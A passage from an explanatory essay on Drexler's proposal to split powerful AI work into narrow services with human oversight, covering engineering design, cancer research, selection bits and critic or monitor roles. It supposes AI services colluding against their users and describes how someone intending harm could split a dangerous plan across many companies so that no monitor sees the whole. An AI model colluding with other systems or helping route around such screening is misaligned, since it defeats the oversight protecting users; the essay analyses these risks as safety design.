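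Drexler's main example is engineering design. One system discusses with the client what to build, and another turns the answer into technical specifications. A third generates, simulates and scores designs. Other systems screen the designs before anyone builds them. Drexler expects developers to select against any activity outside the assigned task, because it wastes resources.

Drexler applies the same idea to curing cancer. Separate systems would develop techniques, run experiments, model biology and help allocate funds, while physicians, regulators and patients kept their present roles. People would also keep the strategic decisions, because strategy allows time to think and an AI that can make excellent decisions can instead suggest excellent options. Split-second decisions, as in missile defense, may have to go to machines. In a separate essay, Drexler adds that this arrangement puts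 plans in writing, where people can read them, instead of leaving them hidden inside an agent.

People may supply only a small part of the selection in this arrangement. If the design system tests a million candidates and presents four, it contributes about 18 bits and the client's choice adds 2. The client's influence comes mostly from the specifications, so a mistake in them can matter more than a poor final choice.

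The separate systems might also cooperate against their users. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* proposes giving them opposing roles, such as competitor, critic and monitor, and training them differently. That would make a conspiracy harder, but the explosion at the chemical plant didn't require one. A critic would have prevented the explosion only by examining all 20 parts together.

#### Is the assembled plan any safer?

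One objection is that a weapon designed with help from 20 services would do as much damage as the same weapon designed by a single AI in one search.

Drexler accepts much of this. *Reframing Superintelligence* warns that AI services could empower bad actors and make it easier to build the dangerous agents that the services are meant to replace. It also warns that systems can cause great harm by giving people what they think they want. Drexler's main claim is that powerful planning doesn't require an AI with open-ended goals of its own, and a dangerous plan that a person deliberately assembled doesn't contradict that.

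Dividing the work can still make an unintended disaster less likely, because people can stop between steps and critics can examine the plan as it grows. It offers much less protection against someone who intends the harm, because that person can skip the critics and send each step to a different company, so that no company sees more than one-twentieth of the plan. The companies would have to connect the requests to notice the danger.

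Even people with good intentions might never reach a very hard goal if they approve only the steps they understand. But if they also approve steps they don't understand, the AI would be supplying the foresight.
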